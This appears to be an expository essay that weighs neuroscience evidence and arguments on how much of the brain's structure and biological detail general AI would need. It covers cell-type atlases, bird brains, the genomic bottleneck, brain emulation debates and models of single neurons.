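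The critic also asked why the layout of the cortex is so similar from one person to the next. When engineers train an artificial network several times from different random starting points, a given unit usually ends up with a different job each time. Cannell thought location explained most of the similarity, with the visual cortex becoming visual because signals from the eyes arrive there. He allowed that brainstem activity might prime it before birth, perhaps with a crude template for faces. This reply works, but it gives inherited wiring a larger role. If the genome determines which signals reach which tissue, it can control much of what the tissue learns without specifying the content, which is close to what Byrnes and Marblestone believe.

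*Against cortical reorganisation*, a 2023 paper, interprets the ferret results more modestly. The ferrets only had to detect a light, and the auditory cortex might have managed that by processing the visual signal in the way it normally processes sound. This interpretation still supports Cannell's claim that different areas of cortex run similar algorithms, but it gives less support to the idea that experience can turn any area into any other. Mriganka Sur, who led the ferret research, was also cautious, telling Reuters that other areas could take over from a lost visual cortex "in principle, but not in practice" (reported in Bioprocess Online, 2000).

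Less invasive evidence comes from blind people who find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. Brain scans have shown their visual cortex responding to those echoes, but activity in a region doesn't establish that the person needs it. Echolocation also resembles vision in that both involve working out where objects are and how large they are, so the visual cortex may be performing the same function with a different source of information.

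All this evidence concerns the cortex. It doesn't show whether a general learner could take over the hypothalamus's functions, so it doesn't test Byrnes's main boundary.

### Counting types of cell

Surveys of cell types test that boundary more directly. Every neuron in an animal carries the same genes but uses only some of them. Biologists can identify which genes each cell is using, group the cells that match, and record where each group is. In 2023 this work produced the first atlases of the whole mouse brain, which describe thousands of cell types.

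Chen and Macosko (2026) report in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* that the atlases show the greatest variety of cell types in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum, an output station of the basal ganglia. Researchers had expected to find the greatest variety in the cortex, and Richard Masland, who studied the retina, estimated that it might hold as many as 1,000 types. The cortex and cerebellum contain the most neurons, but their areas mostly contain the same types in slightly different proportions. The same is true of the striatum and hippocampus.

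Chen and Macosko explain the pattern with Byrnes's two subsystems. They describe how the number of cell types T rises with the number of neurons N by a power law:

T = a · N^b

They place the exponent b below 1 for the learning areas and above 1 for the steering areas. With invented exponents of 0.2 and 1.2, for example, a learning area with ten times as many neurons would have only about 1.6 times as many cell types, while a steering area would have about 16 times as many. In their account, learning areas grow by repeating a module, such as the small column of cells that recurs across the cortex, much as engineers enlarge a neural network by adding weights. Steering areas grow by adding new circuits for new jobs.

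Swallowing shows why those jobs might need so many cell types. A circuit in the brainstem has to activate dozens of muscles in the head in the right order and adjust to breathing so that food stays out of the airway. Almost none of this can be reused for sneezing or keeping warm. Chen and Macosko compare such circuits to the part of a company's software that handles tax rules, where somebody has to write out each special case. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of cells can produce thirst, itch or nausea, which supports the idea that the cell types do specific jobs.

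This is the best biological evidence so far for Byrnes's division, but it isn't an independent test. In a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, Chen and Macosko proposed a theory to fit a pattern the atlases had already revealed. Their sorting of regions also leaves some awkward cases, such as the thalamus, which is among the most varied regions but is on neither their list of learning areas nor their list of steering areas. A better test would predict the number of cell types in a region or species before anyone had counted them.

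The number of cell types is also a poor measure of how complicated a region's work is. It depends partly on how finely biologists divide their groups, and two types that use different genes may do much the same computation. More importantly, the count leaves out everything an animal learns. A chess grandmaster's cortex presumably contains the same cell types as a beginner's, because the difference lies in the connections. Similarly, Jonas and Kording's chip has only one physical type of transistor but runs three different games. When other researchers sorted part of the chip's transistors by their wiring, they still got several apparent types.

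The count roughly reflects how much special-purpose design a region inherits. This matters to an engineer because experience can't supply that design. If Chen and Macosko are right, the inherited design is a long list of unrelated items with no single principle behind it. General AI would be harder to build if it needed all of them, but much of the list concerns breathing, digestion and temperature, which a machine doesn't need. The length of the list is therefore a poor guide to how many of its items AI requires.

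### Brains built on other plans

Birds are a natural experiment on whether intelligence needs a mammalian cortex. Crows and some parrots make or use tools and solve problems that many mammals can't. Their equivalent of the cortex, the pallium, lacks the six-layered sheet found in mammals, and many of its neurons sit in clusters instead. Those abilities therefore don't require the exact layout of the mammalian cortex. This is good evidence that more than one arrangement of neurons can support intelligence, and it answers part of the question of depth.

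Birds have a hypothalamus, a brainstem and basal ganglia, as mammals do, so they are no evidence that a brain can manage without these older structures. Chen and Macosko add that the ancestor of all vertebrates already had both a pallium and a hypothalamus, and that even fruit flies have a learning structure, the mushroom body. Every clever animal studied so far combines a learning system with innate drives. But these animals all evolved under pressure to stay alive, so the combination may have more to do with the needs of a body than with what intelligence requires.

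Differences among mammals show that the brain's parts don't evolve independently. Imam, Kielo and colleagues (2026), in *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains*, compared the volumes of brain structures in 182 species. Larger brains have more of nearly everything, so they first worked out how large each structure should be for an animal with a given core brain volume. They then measured how far the actual structure departed from that:

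residual = ln(actual volume) − ln(expected volume)

Species with an unusually large olfactory system, which handles smell, tended to have an unusually small neocortex (correlation −0.63) and a large hippocampus (correlation 0.46). In the nine-banded armadillo, which finds its food by smell, the hippocampus is twice the expected size and the neocortex is 2.8 times smaller than expected. The correlations correspond to about 40% and 21% of the variation in these deviations from expected size, which leaves ample room for other influences.

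The hippocampus grows along with smell, which is odd because smell is only one of its many inputs. Imam and colleagues think the two are wired in a similar way. They took artificial networks trained on images, touch, speech and smells, as well as a model of memory in the hippocampus, and arranged each network's responses on a flat sheet so that similar ones lay close together. Images, touch and speech gave orderly maps, scoring 0.90, 0.86 and 0.89 out of 1 for order. Smell scored 0.11, and the memory model was also disordered. A vision network benefits from connecting neighbouring points, because neighbouring points in a scene are usually related. Forcing the memory model to use local connections made it much worse at applying what it had learned to new cases.

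Imam and colleagues also simulated evolution by moving a single boundary between a region with local wiring and one with scattered wiring. Selecting for a better sense of smell also enlarged the hippocampus. This result largely followed from the model's design, because they had put smell and memory in the same region and divided its units equally between the two. They fairly present it as a demonstration that such a simple mechanism could work.

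On the disputed divisions, the study mainly shows that "the learning subsystem" covers more than one kind of learner. That supports Cannell's decision to list the hippocampus separately, and it suggests that a developer who has something like a neocortex may still lack something like a hippocampus. The study doesn't show that engineers must build in the brain's wiring. When Imam and colleagues trained networks with no wiring plan, those that learned from images, touch and speech developed local connections by themselves. Imam told SciTechDaily that giving AI a brain-like starting architecture might help it learn as efficiently as a brain does. That would make training general AI more efficient, but it wouldn't show that general AI is impossible without such an architecture.

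### Coordination across the whole brain

Some neuroscientists think that dividing the brain into parts misses what makes it intelligent. Ramsey Wilcox, Aron Barbey and colleagues tested this idea in *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome* (2026), using scans and test scores from 831 healthy young adults. They combined maps of the brain's long fibres with recordings of its activity at rest, and tried to predict each person's general ability. Petrova (2026) reports in *Scientists just mapped the brain architecture that underlies human intelligence* that models using connections across the whole brain predicted ability better than models using any single network. Higher scores correlated with weak long-distance connections, and with brains that combined tight local clusters with short routes between them. The University of Notre Dame, where Wilcox and Barbey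 work, says the pattern also held in a separate sample of 145 adults.

Barbey concludes that general AI may need more than a growing collection of specialised abilities. He may be right, but this study can't show it. "General intelligence" here means the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others, and the study compares people to explain why some score higher. Like the ten-ability list, it therefore can't detect the role of what everyone shares, such as a working hippocampus and hypothalamus. The data are also correlational, so mental work may have shaped the connections instead of the other way round.

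Later work makes the finding look less specific. One of the study's claims is that intelligent brains have hubs that can push the rest of the brain into hard-to-reach states. Ng, Feusner and Hawco (2026), in *Structural and dynamic functional controllability*, used the same public collection of scans and found that measures of this control predicted ability about as well as adding up the strength of each region's connections. In a much larger preprint, *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome*, Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues (2026) studied 38,824 people and found modest links between wiring and ability in most of the brain. For whole-brain measures based on the number of connections, the typical association was 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect match. When they adjusted the counts for the volume of each region, the average association for individual regions fell from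 0.10 to 0.03, so much of the effect may come from larger brains having more wiring.

Coordination is also compatible with separate parts. If the brain had specialised subsystems, we would expect tight local clusters, with long connections carrying results between them. For the subsystem view, this means that a list of required parts is incomplete, because a developer must also make the parts work together.

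The table rates each kind of evidence by how much it should move someone who hasn't yet chosen between the divisions.

| Evidence | What it favours | How strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to large regions | Separate parts, at a coarse scale | Moderately, where there is a double dissociation; weakly on what each part computes |
| Jonas and Kording's chip | Caution about reading functions from damage | Strongly as a warning; it doesn't count against separate parts |
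| Rewired ferrets | Similar learning machinery across sensory cortex | Moderately; it doesn't test the steering regions |
| Blind echolocators | The same | Weakly |
| Cell types | Byrnes's division between learning and steering | Moderately on where inherited design sits; weakly on how much of it AI needs |
| Bird brains | Freedom to build the learner in more than one way | Strongly on the layout of the cortex; not at all on doing without drives |
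| Brain volumes in 182 mammals | At least two styles of wiring among the learning areas | Moderately |
| Scans of whole-brain coordination | Treating the links between parts as a problem in their own right | Weakly |

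## Arguments over how much biological detail matters

Studies of brain injuries, rewired ferrets and the number of cell types help to locate the boundaries between the brain's parts, but they give engineers much less guidance on how closely to copy each part. A model of the hippocampus might reproduce only its inputs and outputs, or it might track every protein at every synapse. People have argued about the right level of detail mostly from general principles, such as how many ways the parts of a brain could interact and how little information the genome can hold.

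### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who also funded a brain research institute, and his colleague Mark Greaves named the complexity brake in 2011. Their MIT Technology Review article, *The Singularity Isn't Near*, responded to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to far surpass human intelligence by about 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that faster computers are not enough without the right software, which developers could get by understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three approaches were unlikely to succeed in time.

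Allen and Greaves expected slow progress in understanding the brain because of the complexity brake. They argued that scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories as they go deeper into a natural system. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *The Complexity Brake*, they wrote that evolution and the environment have shaped each of the brain's structures and circuits separately, whereas a computer has billions of identical transistors in regular arrays. They also doubted that a scan would get around the problem. The article discussed in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* gives the example of a bird, whose flight cannot be simulated from a complete diagram of its anatomy without also knowing how the parts work together.

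The bird example is awkward for Allen and Greaves, since engineers built aeroplanes without simulating a bird. The brake slows anyone who needs to understand the brain in full, but it slows AI developers taking the third route, building from scratch, only if they need that understanding too. Allen and Greaves thought the brake also applied to this route. As AI Impacts points out, they offered too little support to judge how fast either field was moving or how far it had to go. They also described scientific progress as irregular, with "unpredictable flashes of insight" between long stretches of laboratory work, according to the extracts in *Existential risk from AI*. That is a good reason to distrust forecasts of steady progress towards 2045, but unpredictable insights could also come early.

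Allen and Greaves contrasted uniform transistors with the brain, which they saw as a collection of one-off designs. Their description seems to fit the brainstem and hypothalamus better than the cortex, where cell atlases show that different areas mostly share the same cell types.

### Counting the ways parts could interact

In *Modular Biological Complexity* (2012), the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who became chief scientific officer of Allen's institute, describes living systems as huge numbers of very different parts that interact over distances from nanometres to metres and over times from microseconds to years. He argues that fully understanding such a system requires probing a large fraction of those interactions, by experiment or by computer.

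His count uses Bell numbers. The Bell number of n is the number of ways to sort n different objects into groups. Three parts, A, B and C, give five groupings:

- all three separate
- A with B, and C alone
- A with C, and B alone
- B with C, and A alone
- all three together

Ten parts can be grouped in 115,975 ways. In Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain*, the chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar describes Koch's estimate for 2 million neurons in the visual cortex. Analysing every grouping would take around 10 million years, even if the speed of analysis kept improving in line with Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The number of possible groupings, known as the Bell number, has about 9.6 million digits for 2 million neurons. Repeated doubling keeps the estimate in the millions of years because the number of groupings analysed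 gains digits at a steady rate.

Koch also offered a way out, which he took from electronics. If parts form modules, a scientist can study the inside of each module and then study how the modules combine. Suppose ten parts split into two modules of five. Five parts have 52 groupings, and two modules have 2, since they are either together or apart:

52 + 52 + 2 = 106

That is about a thousandth of 115,975. The reduction depends on the modules being real, meaning that a part inside one module affects the other module only through its own module's overall behavior. Jogalekar warned that nobody knows exactly how to define the brain's modules, and that they may change from moment to moment.

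The larger number also assumes that every possible grouping might behave in its own way and needs a separate check. But two neurons with no connection, direct or indirect, and no shared chemistry have no interaction to study. Ten parts have only 45 pairs, and if each of Koch's 2 million neurons had 1,000 connections, there would be 2 billion connections to examine. That is a lot of work, but 2 billion is far smaller than a number with millions of digits. Scientists also use rules to predict combinations they have never tested. Jonas and Kording's games chip has an enormous Bell number, yet engineers understand it because they know its rules and modules.

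Koch's calculation is best read as an argument that neuroscientists must find the brain's modules, since brute force won't work. It is not an estimate of how long AI will take. It also concerns complete understanding, which is more than a developer needs to reproduce one useful function.

### Whether signals are insulated from everything else

If a brain part's signals are largely independent of the rest of its biology, an engineer can copy the signals and leave out the rest. The economist Robin Hanson used this argument to defend whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's behaviour by copying its parts and connections.

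In *Signal Mappers Decouple*, Hanson notes that any physical device has far more properties than the signals it handles. A telephone has a temperature, a weight and trillions of jostling atoms, and none of them should affect the call. A device that must reliably turn inputs into outputs therefore has to insulate its signals from nearly all its other properties. Brains should have this insulation too, because evolution selected them for processing signals. The weather wasn't selected to process signals, and Hanson thinks this is why forecasters can't find a few variables that capture it for long.

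Hanson pointed out that about 200,000 people were then using cochlear implants, which turn sound into electrical signals for the auditory nerve without simulating the tissue they replace. He also noted that people go on functioning after a knock on the head or a moderate dose of a drug that interferes with neurotransmitters. He thought an emulation that worked like a person on mild drugs would be good enough for most jobs.

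Both kinds of evidence give the argument only limited support. An implant replaces one early stage of hearing, and a living brain then learns to interpret its signals. The drug example shows that the brain tolerates some changes in its chemistry, but not that it could work without that chemistry.

The technology writer Timothy Lee made a more basic objection. He pointed out that one computer can imitate another because engineers wrote a specification of the details that matter. Nobody wrote one for the brain, so a modeller has to guess what to leave out, and small errors may grow as they do in weather forecasts. In *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, Lee added that cochlear implants support his side. Engineers had known for more than a century how to turn sound into electricity, and they built the implants from an understanding of what an ear does. They have no comparable understanding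 of most of the brain.

A later result weakened Lee's other example, protein folding. He used it to show that scientists can know all the parts of a system, and the rules they follow, without being able to predict the result. He thought even the most powerful computers were unlikely to predict the shape of an arbitrary protein within our lifetimes. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements, by learning from known structures instead of simulating the physics. One of Lee's commenters had already objected that a problem can be intractable in its hardest cases and still be manageable in typical ones.

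AlphaFold shows that a learned shortcut can replace a detailed simulation, even in an evolved system without a specification, though it doesn't show that brain emulation will work. This might not have troubled Lee much, because he said in the same discussion that strong AI, if it ever came, would probably come from a high-level understanding of the brain that programmers then reimplemented from scratch. He disagreed with Hanson about copying brains, and his argument doesn't rule out general AI by other means.

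### Thompson's circuit

Hanson's claim that both designers and evolution must insulate signals has a well-known counterexample. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to configure a chip whose logic gates a program can rewire. He tested many configurations on the physical chip, kept those that best told two tones apart, and varied them to produce the next generation. According to Byrnes's *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, the evolved circuit did the job with just 37 gates, which seemed too few. It used some transistors as something other than on/off switches, and it apparently relied on stray electromagnetic effects or coupling through the power supply. It also behaved differently on other chips of the same model.

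Thompson's circuit shows that selection will use any physical effect that helps, even one an engineer wouldn't count as part of the signal. Neurons stretch, swell, leak chemicals and sit among other kinds of cell, and Byrnes expects evolution to have occasionally used many of these physical properties.

Thompson's circuit is nevertheless a poor model of a brain in one respect, because it only had to work on one chip in one laboratory. A brain design has to work in millions of bodies that differ in size, age, temperature and wiring. Selection would remove a circuit that depended on one individual's quirks, but it could keep an effect that was the same in every body, such as the influence of a hormone. So we should expect brains to depend less on the physical details of their parts than Thompson's circuit did, but more than a telephone does.

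Byrnes argues instead that the circuit's function was simple, however strange its mechanism, and that any competent engineer could build another device that tells two tones apart. He makes the same point about a cluster of some thirty neurons that controls rhythmic stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. Biologists have mapped its connections and studied it for decades without fully explaining how it works, but it produces a rhythm that a programmer can write in one line of code. He concludes that when a brain circuit does something useful, people can work out what that is and write a program that does it too.

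Byrnes adopts Marr's distinction between function and mechanism but adds a stronger claim, that the function is always simple enough to write down. Trained neural networks are a reason to doubt this, because nobody can replace a language model's billions of weights with a readable program that does the same job. The claim is easier to defend for learning algorithms than for what they learn, since the procedure that trained the model is short and readable. For much the same reason, Byrnes is most confident about the cortex, which he regards as a fairly uniform learner.

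Byrnes is less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus. An inborn reaction might have survived because it helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in only 499, so it would have no simple purpose. If general AI needed many such reactions, a developer could not derive them from a clear statement of their function. Byrnes also doubts that a scan of every neuron and synapse would be enough to recreate a particular person, partly because of the odd circuits he expects in the brainstem. Which details matter therefore depends on what is being built, and a machine that does office work may not need quirks that a copy of someone's personality would.

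### Is a cell easier to model than a brain?

Hanson and Byrnes agree that most biological detail is irrelevant to intelligence, but they disagree about at what level an engineer should leave it out. In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, Hanson compares two routes to human-level AI. Emulation needs good scans, fast computers and a working substitute for each type of brain cell, while ordinary AI needs a working substitute for nearly everything useful that a whole brain does.

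The simplest adequate model of a brain could be simpler than the simplest adequate model of a cell, even though a brain itself can't be simpler than the cells inside it. This would require intelligence to have a simple solution that evolution missed, and cells to be hard to simplify. Hanson thought this combination unlikely. He noted that where researchers had modelled brain tissue successfully, in the early stages of sight and hearing, the cells' contribution looked simple. He also saw intelligence as a large collection of separate abilities, and he expected a system with all of them to be complicated even if each one was simple.

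Byrnes in effect takes the other side of the bet. His view has gained support since Hanson wrote, because a single training method has given language models a wide range of abilities that nobody programmed individually. Hanson's side of the bet also depends on how much of a neuron's behaviour a simple formula can capture, which researchers can measure by simulating neurons.

### What fits in a genome

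The genome's size seems to settle part of the argument, because whatever the brain inherits has to pass through it. DNA has four letters, so each base pair holds 2 bits. Khan and Venkatesan (2024), in *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence*, give the human genome 3.2 billion base pairs and the brain 86 billion neurons. The whole genome therefore holds

3.2 billion × 2 bits ÷ 8 = 0.8 billion bytes, or 0.8 gigabytes.

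Now suppose each neuron connects to 1,000 others. Picking out one neuron from 86 billion takes 37 bits, so a list of all the connections would need

86 billion × 1,000 × 37 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 400 trillion bytes, or 0.4 petabytes.

The genomic bottleneck is the mismatch in size between the genome and a list of the brain's connections, which would be about 500,000 times larger even without the strength of each connection.

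Kurzweil inferred from the size of the genome that the brain's design must be fairly simple. He estimated that the genome would shrink to about 50 million bytes without its repetition, and that half of this, equivalent to roughly a million lines of code, concerned the brain. His figures for the compressed genome varied, and in a letter to Commentary he gave a range of 30 to 100 million bytes. In his reply to Allen, excerpted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), he said that neural circuits could not all be unique because the genome could not hold so many designs. He thought the cortex instead contains around a billion copies of a pattern-recognising module.

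This is a good answer to the claim that evolution refined every circuit separately. But Allen and Greaves credited the refinement to both evolution and environmental factors, and experience can shape each circuit differently without the genome having to encode the differences. Kurzweil accepted that experience adds a great deal of information, but pointed out that AI systems can learn from experience too.

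The biologist PZ Myers attacked the inference in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* (2010), where he described the genome as the data and development as the program. DNA specifies molecular tools, and a brain takes shape as billions of cells use those tools and respond to one another. He gave the example of RHEB, a protein only 184 amino acids long. Biologists couldn't tell from its sequence what it does, and had to discover by experiment how it works with other proteins to control cell growth and multiplication.

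Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to derive a brain from its genome and had used the genome only to estimate how complicated the brain's design was. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, answered that the estimate fails too, because a small seed can start a process that keeps adding information. He compared it to counting the transistors in an Intel processor to estimate how much work went into Microsoft Word.

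A concept from mathematics helps to separate what each of them got right. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that generates it. That length depends on the language of the program, but only up to a constant:

K(brain, in computer code) ≤ K(brain, in DNA) + c

Here c is the length of a computer program that does with DNA what a fertilised egg and its surroundings do. Kurzweil in effect ignored c, and Myers objected that nobody knows how to write that program. The laws of chemistry that would make up much of it may be fairly short to state, but running them for every molecule in a growing embryo would be computationally infeasible. So Kurzweil was probably right that a compact description of a newborn's brain exists, but it doesn't follow that anyone could read it out of the genome or run it.

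Myers's comparison with Word is weaker than it looks. Word's code came from outside the processor, just as a person's knowledge comes from outside the genome, and developers can supply knowledge to a machine through training. He also stressed that each neuron in the cortex is "as unique as a snowflake" and that the genome doesn't specify the differences. Those differences must then come from experience or from chance in development. A machine can have experience too. If the differences come from chance, no particular set of them can be essential, because other people's brains work with different sets, though a machine might still need some variety among its units.

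### How a few rules can wire a brain

In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, Kurzweil argued that such a small genome can produce 100 trillion connections because it specifies processes that start out random and then organise themselves. In *A Theory of Natural Intelligence*, von der Malsburg, Stadelmann and Grewe (2022) describe in more detail how wiring could organise itself. Their main example is the path from the eye to the brain. Nerve fibres from the retina reach their target in a fairly random order, but they soon rearrange themselves so that neighbouring points in the eye connect to neighbouring points in the brain. Connections produce activity, which strengthens some connections and weakens others, and the new connections then change the activity. This loop repeats until the pattern settles. The genome needs to specify only the rules of the loop and a rough starting layout.

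They argue that this makes the brain's wiring highly regular, and that people can learn from few examples because this regularity resembles that of the natural world. Experiments support the account of how fibres from the eye find their places, but extending it to ideas and imagination is a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, a developer would have to find the right rules of growth but could ignore most of the molecules that carry them out.

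Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, drew a different conclusion than Kurzweil from the same mismatch in size between genome and brain. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), he argues that the small genome holds compressed rules for building circuits that already work at birth, and that most animal behaviour comes from those circuits rather than from clever learning. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

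Zador didn't think inborn structure and learning compete. Rats have cells in the hippocampus that become active in particular places, and these appear the first time a pup explores outside the nest. A rat is born with the ability to map places using these cells, but it has to learn the map itself. This goes against Cannell's view that evolution supplied little beyond a learner and crude preferences. It is closer to Byrnes's view, though Zador also puts inborn structure in learning areas such as the hippocampus.

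The evidence that animals rely on inborn structure is strong, but it is less certain that machines need it too. Zador explains why evolution favours inborn skill with two imaginary species that end up equally capable. One performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while the other starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. The first outcompetes the second because more of its young survive the month and breed sooner. This pressure doesn't apply to a machine in training. Developers can also copy all of a trained network's weights, so each copy starts with everything the original learned, without a genome limiting how much can be passed on. Built-in structure may still greatly reduce the data a machine needs, which matters most where data is expensive to collect, as it is for robots.

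### Squeezing a network through a bottleneck

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues later tested whether a small set of rules can carry useful abilities. They used a small artificial network as the genome and a larger one as the brain. The small network received labels for two units in the large one and produced the strength of the connection between them. It had far too few weights to store each connection separately, so it had to find regularities among the connections.

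The small network could be several orders of magnitude smaller than the full list of weights, and the large network it generated could still perform nearly as well before any training of its own as a fully trained one. The generated networks also learned new tasks better on complex problems, though not on simple ones. This suggests that compression kept the generally useful structure and dropped details specific to the original task.

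These results support Zador's claim that a short description can encode real ability, but they come from artificial networks much smaller than a brain. Diamond's *DNA to AI*, an article from Cold Spring Harbor, puts the brain's own compression at about 400,000-fold, which technology can't yet match. The experiment also tested only one way of turning a short code into wiring, and embryos use a very different one. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024), from Zador's laboratory, makes the general point that development has to follow orderly rules and can't be a "look-up table", but those rules are still to be discovered.

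### A short design can be hard to find

Shuvaev and colleagues' network was small, but they still had to train it before it generated anything useful. The genome argument concerns only the size of a design, not how hard the design is to find. For example, a safe's combination may be six digits long, but someone who doesn't know it may need a million attempts to open the safe.

Kurzweil's 25 million bytes are 200 million bits, which allow 2^200,000,000 different designs, too many for anyone to try. Finding a good design doesn't require trying them all, because many different designs may work, evolution kept partial successes and built on them, and engineers can calculate which small changes would improve a network. How long the search takes depends on how common good designs are and how informative the failures are, neither of which can be inferred from the genome's length.

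AI's history shows that a short program can take decades to discover. A programmer can now write a small transformer and its training code in a few hundred lines, but researchers had been working on artificial neural networks since the 1940s and 1950s, and they didn't publish the transformer until 2017. A correct estimate in 1960 that the code would be short would have been almost useless for predicting when they would develop it.

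Zador tried to judge how hard the search was from how long evolution took. Vertebrates appeared about 500 million years ago, and the basic plan of the neocortex was in place by about 100 million years ago, but modern humans have existed for only a few hundred thousand years. He inferred that language and reasoning may be fairly easy to add once a machine has the abilities of a mouse, and recommended building those abilities first. Language models have already departed from that order, and from Bennett's five steps, by learning from human writing, but no comparable record exists of how a mouse uses its muscles from moment to moment.

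## Simulated neurons and small brains as tests of that detail

The size of the genome doesn't reveal which biological details a working copy needs. Researchers can test this more directly by building a model that omits a layer of biology, such as the chemistry of synapses, and checking whether the behaviour still occurs. If it does, that behaviour doesn't depend on the omitted layer. A failure is harder to interpret, because the modeller may have got something else wrong.

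### Imitating one neuron

The simplest model in common use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It reduces the whole cell to a single voltage V, which leaks away over time and changes with each incoming pulse:

V ← V · (1 − Δt/τ) + Σ wᵢ · sᵢ

Here Δt is the time step, τ sets how slowly the voltage leaks, wᵢ is the strength of synapse i, and sᵢ is 1 if a pulse has just arrived there and 0 otherwise. When V crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets.

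Real cortical neurons receive thousands of inputs along branches called dendrites, where the inputs affect one another. Many of the synapses that excite a neuron have NMDA receptors, which pass more current when the membrane around them is already active. Several neighbouring inputs can therefore have a combined effect larger than the sum of their separate effects.

*Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) includes a 2021 study in which Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how much this adds. They fed random pulses to a detailed simulation of a neuron from rat cortex and recorded more than 200 hours of simulated activity. They then trained artificial networks to predict from the inputs alone whether the neuron would fire in each millisecond. A network's score was the chance that it rated a moment when the neuron fired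 higher than a moment when it didn't. Guessing would score 0.5, and they required a network to reach 0.991.

Only networks with five to eight layers reached that score. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors and raised the input rate to keep the neuron firing as often as before, one hidden layer was enough. An integrate-and-fire neuron needed only one hidden unit. So most of the neuron's complexity came from the receptors and the branches they sit on.

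The number of layers also depends on the kind of network doing the imitating. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, imitated the same simulated neuron with a network that updates a few internal memories at each step. In simplified form, each memory m mixes its old value with a new input u:

m ← κ · m + (1 − κ) · u, where κ = e^(−Δt/τ)

With a step of 1 millisecond and a τ of 25 milliseconds, κ is about 0.96, so 37% of the old value remains after 25 milliseconds. About 20 such memories were enough. The 2021 network had no running memory, so it had to reprocess the previous 153 milliseconds of input for each prediction.

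| Neuron imitated | Imitating network | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed model with NMDA receptors | Seven layers, no running memory | About 9 million |
| The same | Standard network with memory (LSTM) | 266,000 |
| The same | Expressive Leaky Memory neuron | 53,000 |
| The same | Variant that first adds up the inputs on each branch | 8,104 |

The figure of 9 million comes from *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, which also reports that performance had nearly levelled off at four layers. The often-quoted "five to eight layers" therefore depends on the performance threshold Beniaguev and his colleagues chose.

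The smallest version has about six adjustable numbers for each of the neuron's 1,278 inputs. That is more than the single weight per input in an integrate-and-fire neuron, but far fewer than the seven-layer network suggested. Spieler and colleagues could compress much of the apparent complexity once they chose a suitable form. Knowledge of the neuron's biology helped them find that form, although the resulting algorithm is short and leaves out most of the biological mechanism. The smallest version relies on information about which synapses are neighbours, and its predictions got worse when they scrambled that information.

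Both studies imitated a simulation, so neither can show the effect of anything the simulation leaves out. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* also reports that simulated human neurons are harder to imitate than simulated rat neurons. Beniaguev believes that details inside single neurons have large effects on whole brain circuits. His thesis proposes testing this by building networks of realistic neurons and finding out which biological features matter for which tasks. Such a test would bear more directly on AI, because a developer can also get more complicated behaviour by adding more simple units.

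### One rhythm from many settings

A circuit can tolerate a lot of variation in its parts. One example is the crab and lobster stomach circuit that Byrnes discussed. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit, varying the synapse strengths and cell properties. Very different versions produced almost the same rhythm.

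Not every setting works, though. Suppose the rhythm appeared only when the strengths of two connections multiplied to 12. Strengths of 2 and 6 would work, as would 6 and 2, but averaging the two circuits gives 4 and 4, which multiply to 16 and fail. Someone who measured many animals and built a circuit from the average values could end up with one that doesn't produce the rhythm. An engineer could instead search for any combination that works, which wouldn't require the animals' values.

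But the circuit doesn't always produce the same rhythm. Neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons and synapses behave, can reconfigure it without altering its wiring. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, cite the crab's stomach circuit as an example of neuromodulation strengthening or selecting connections from a set of possible circuits.

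These findings are compatible, because Prinz, Bucher and Marder looked for one target rhythm. Two versions of the circuit that match at rest might respond differently to the same neuromodulator, and a test without neuromodulators would miss the difference. A machine that has to switch between ways of working needs some equivalent of this control. A few signals that adjust many connections at once might be enough, without simulating the chemicals.

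### The worm's missing signals

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. Biologists published a map of their connections in 1986, but it had a major gap in the nerve cord along the belly. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, a paper from 2011, earlier researchers had filled the gap by assuming without good reason that some neurons were typical of others.

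Randi and colleagues tested how well the wiring predicts activity. They used light to activate neurons one at a time in 113 worms and recorded how other neurons responded over the next 30 seconds. They covered 23,433 pairs, about two-thirds of all the possible pairs in the head, and 6% of these passed a strict test for a reliable response. They then compared the measurements with a simulation based on the wiring. They scored the fit with R²:

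R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences from the average)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the average response every time scores 0. The wiring simulation scored below 0. Pairs for which it predicted a large response did tend to respond more strongly, but it got the sizes of the responses badly wrong.

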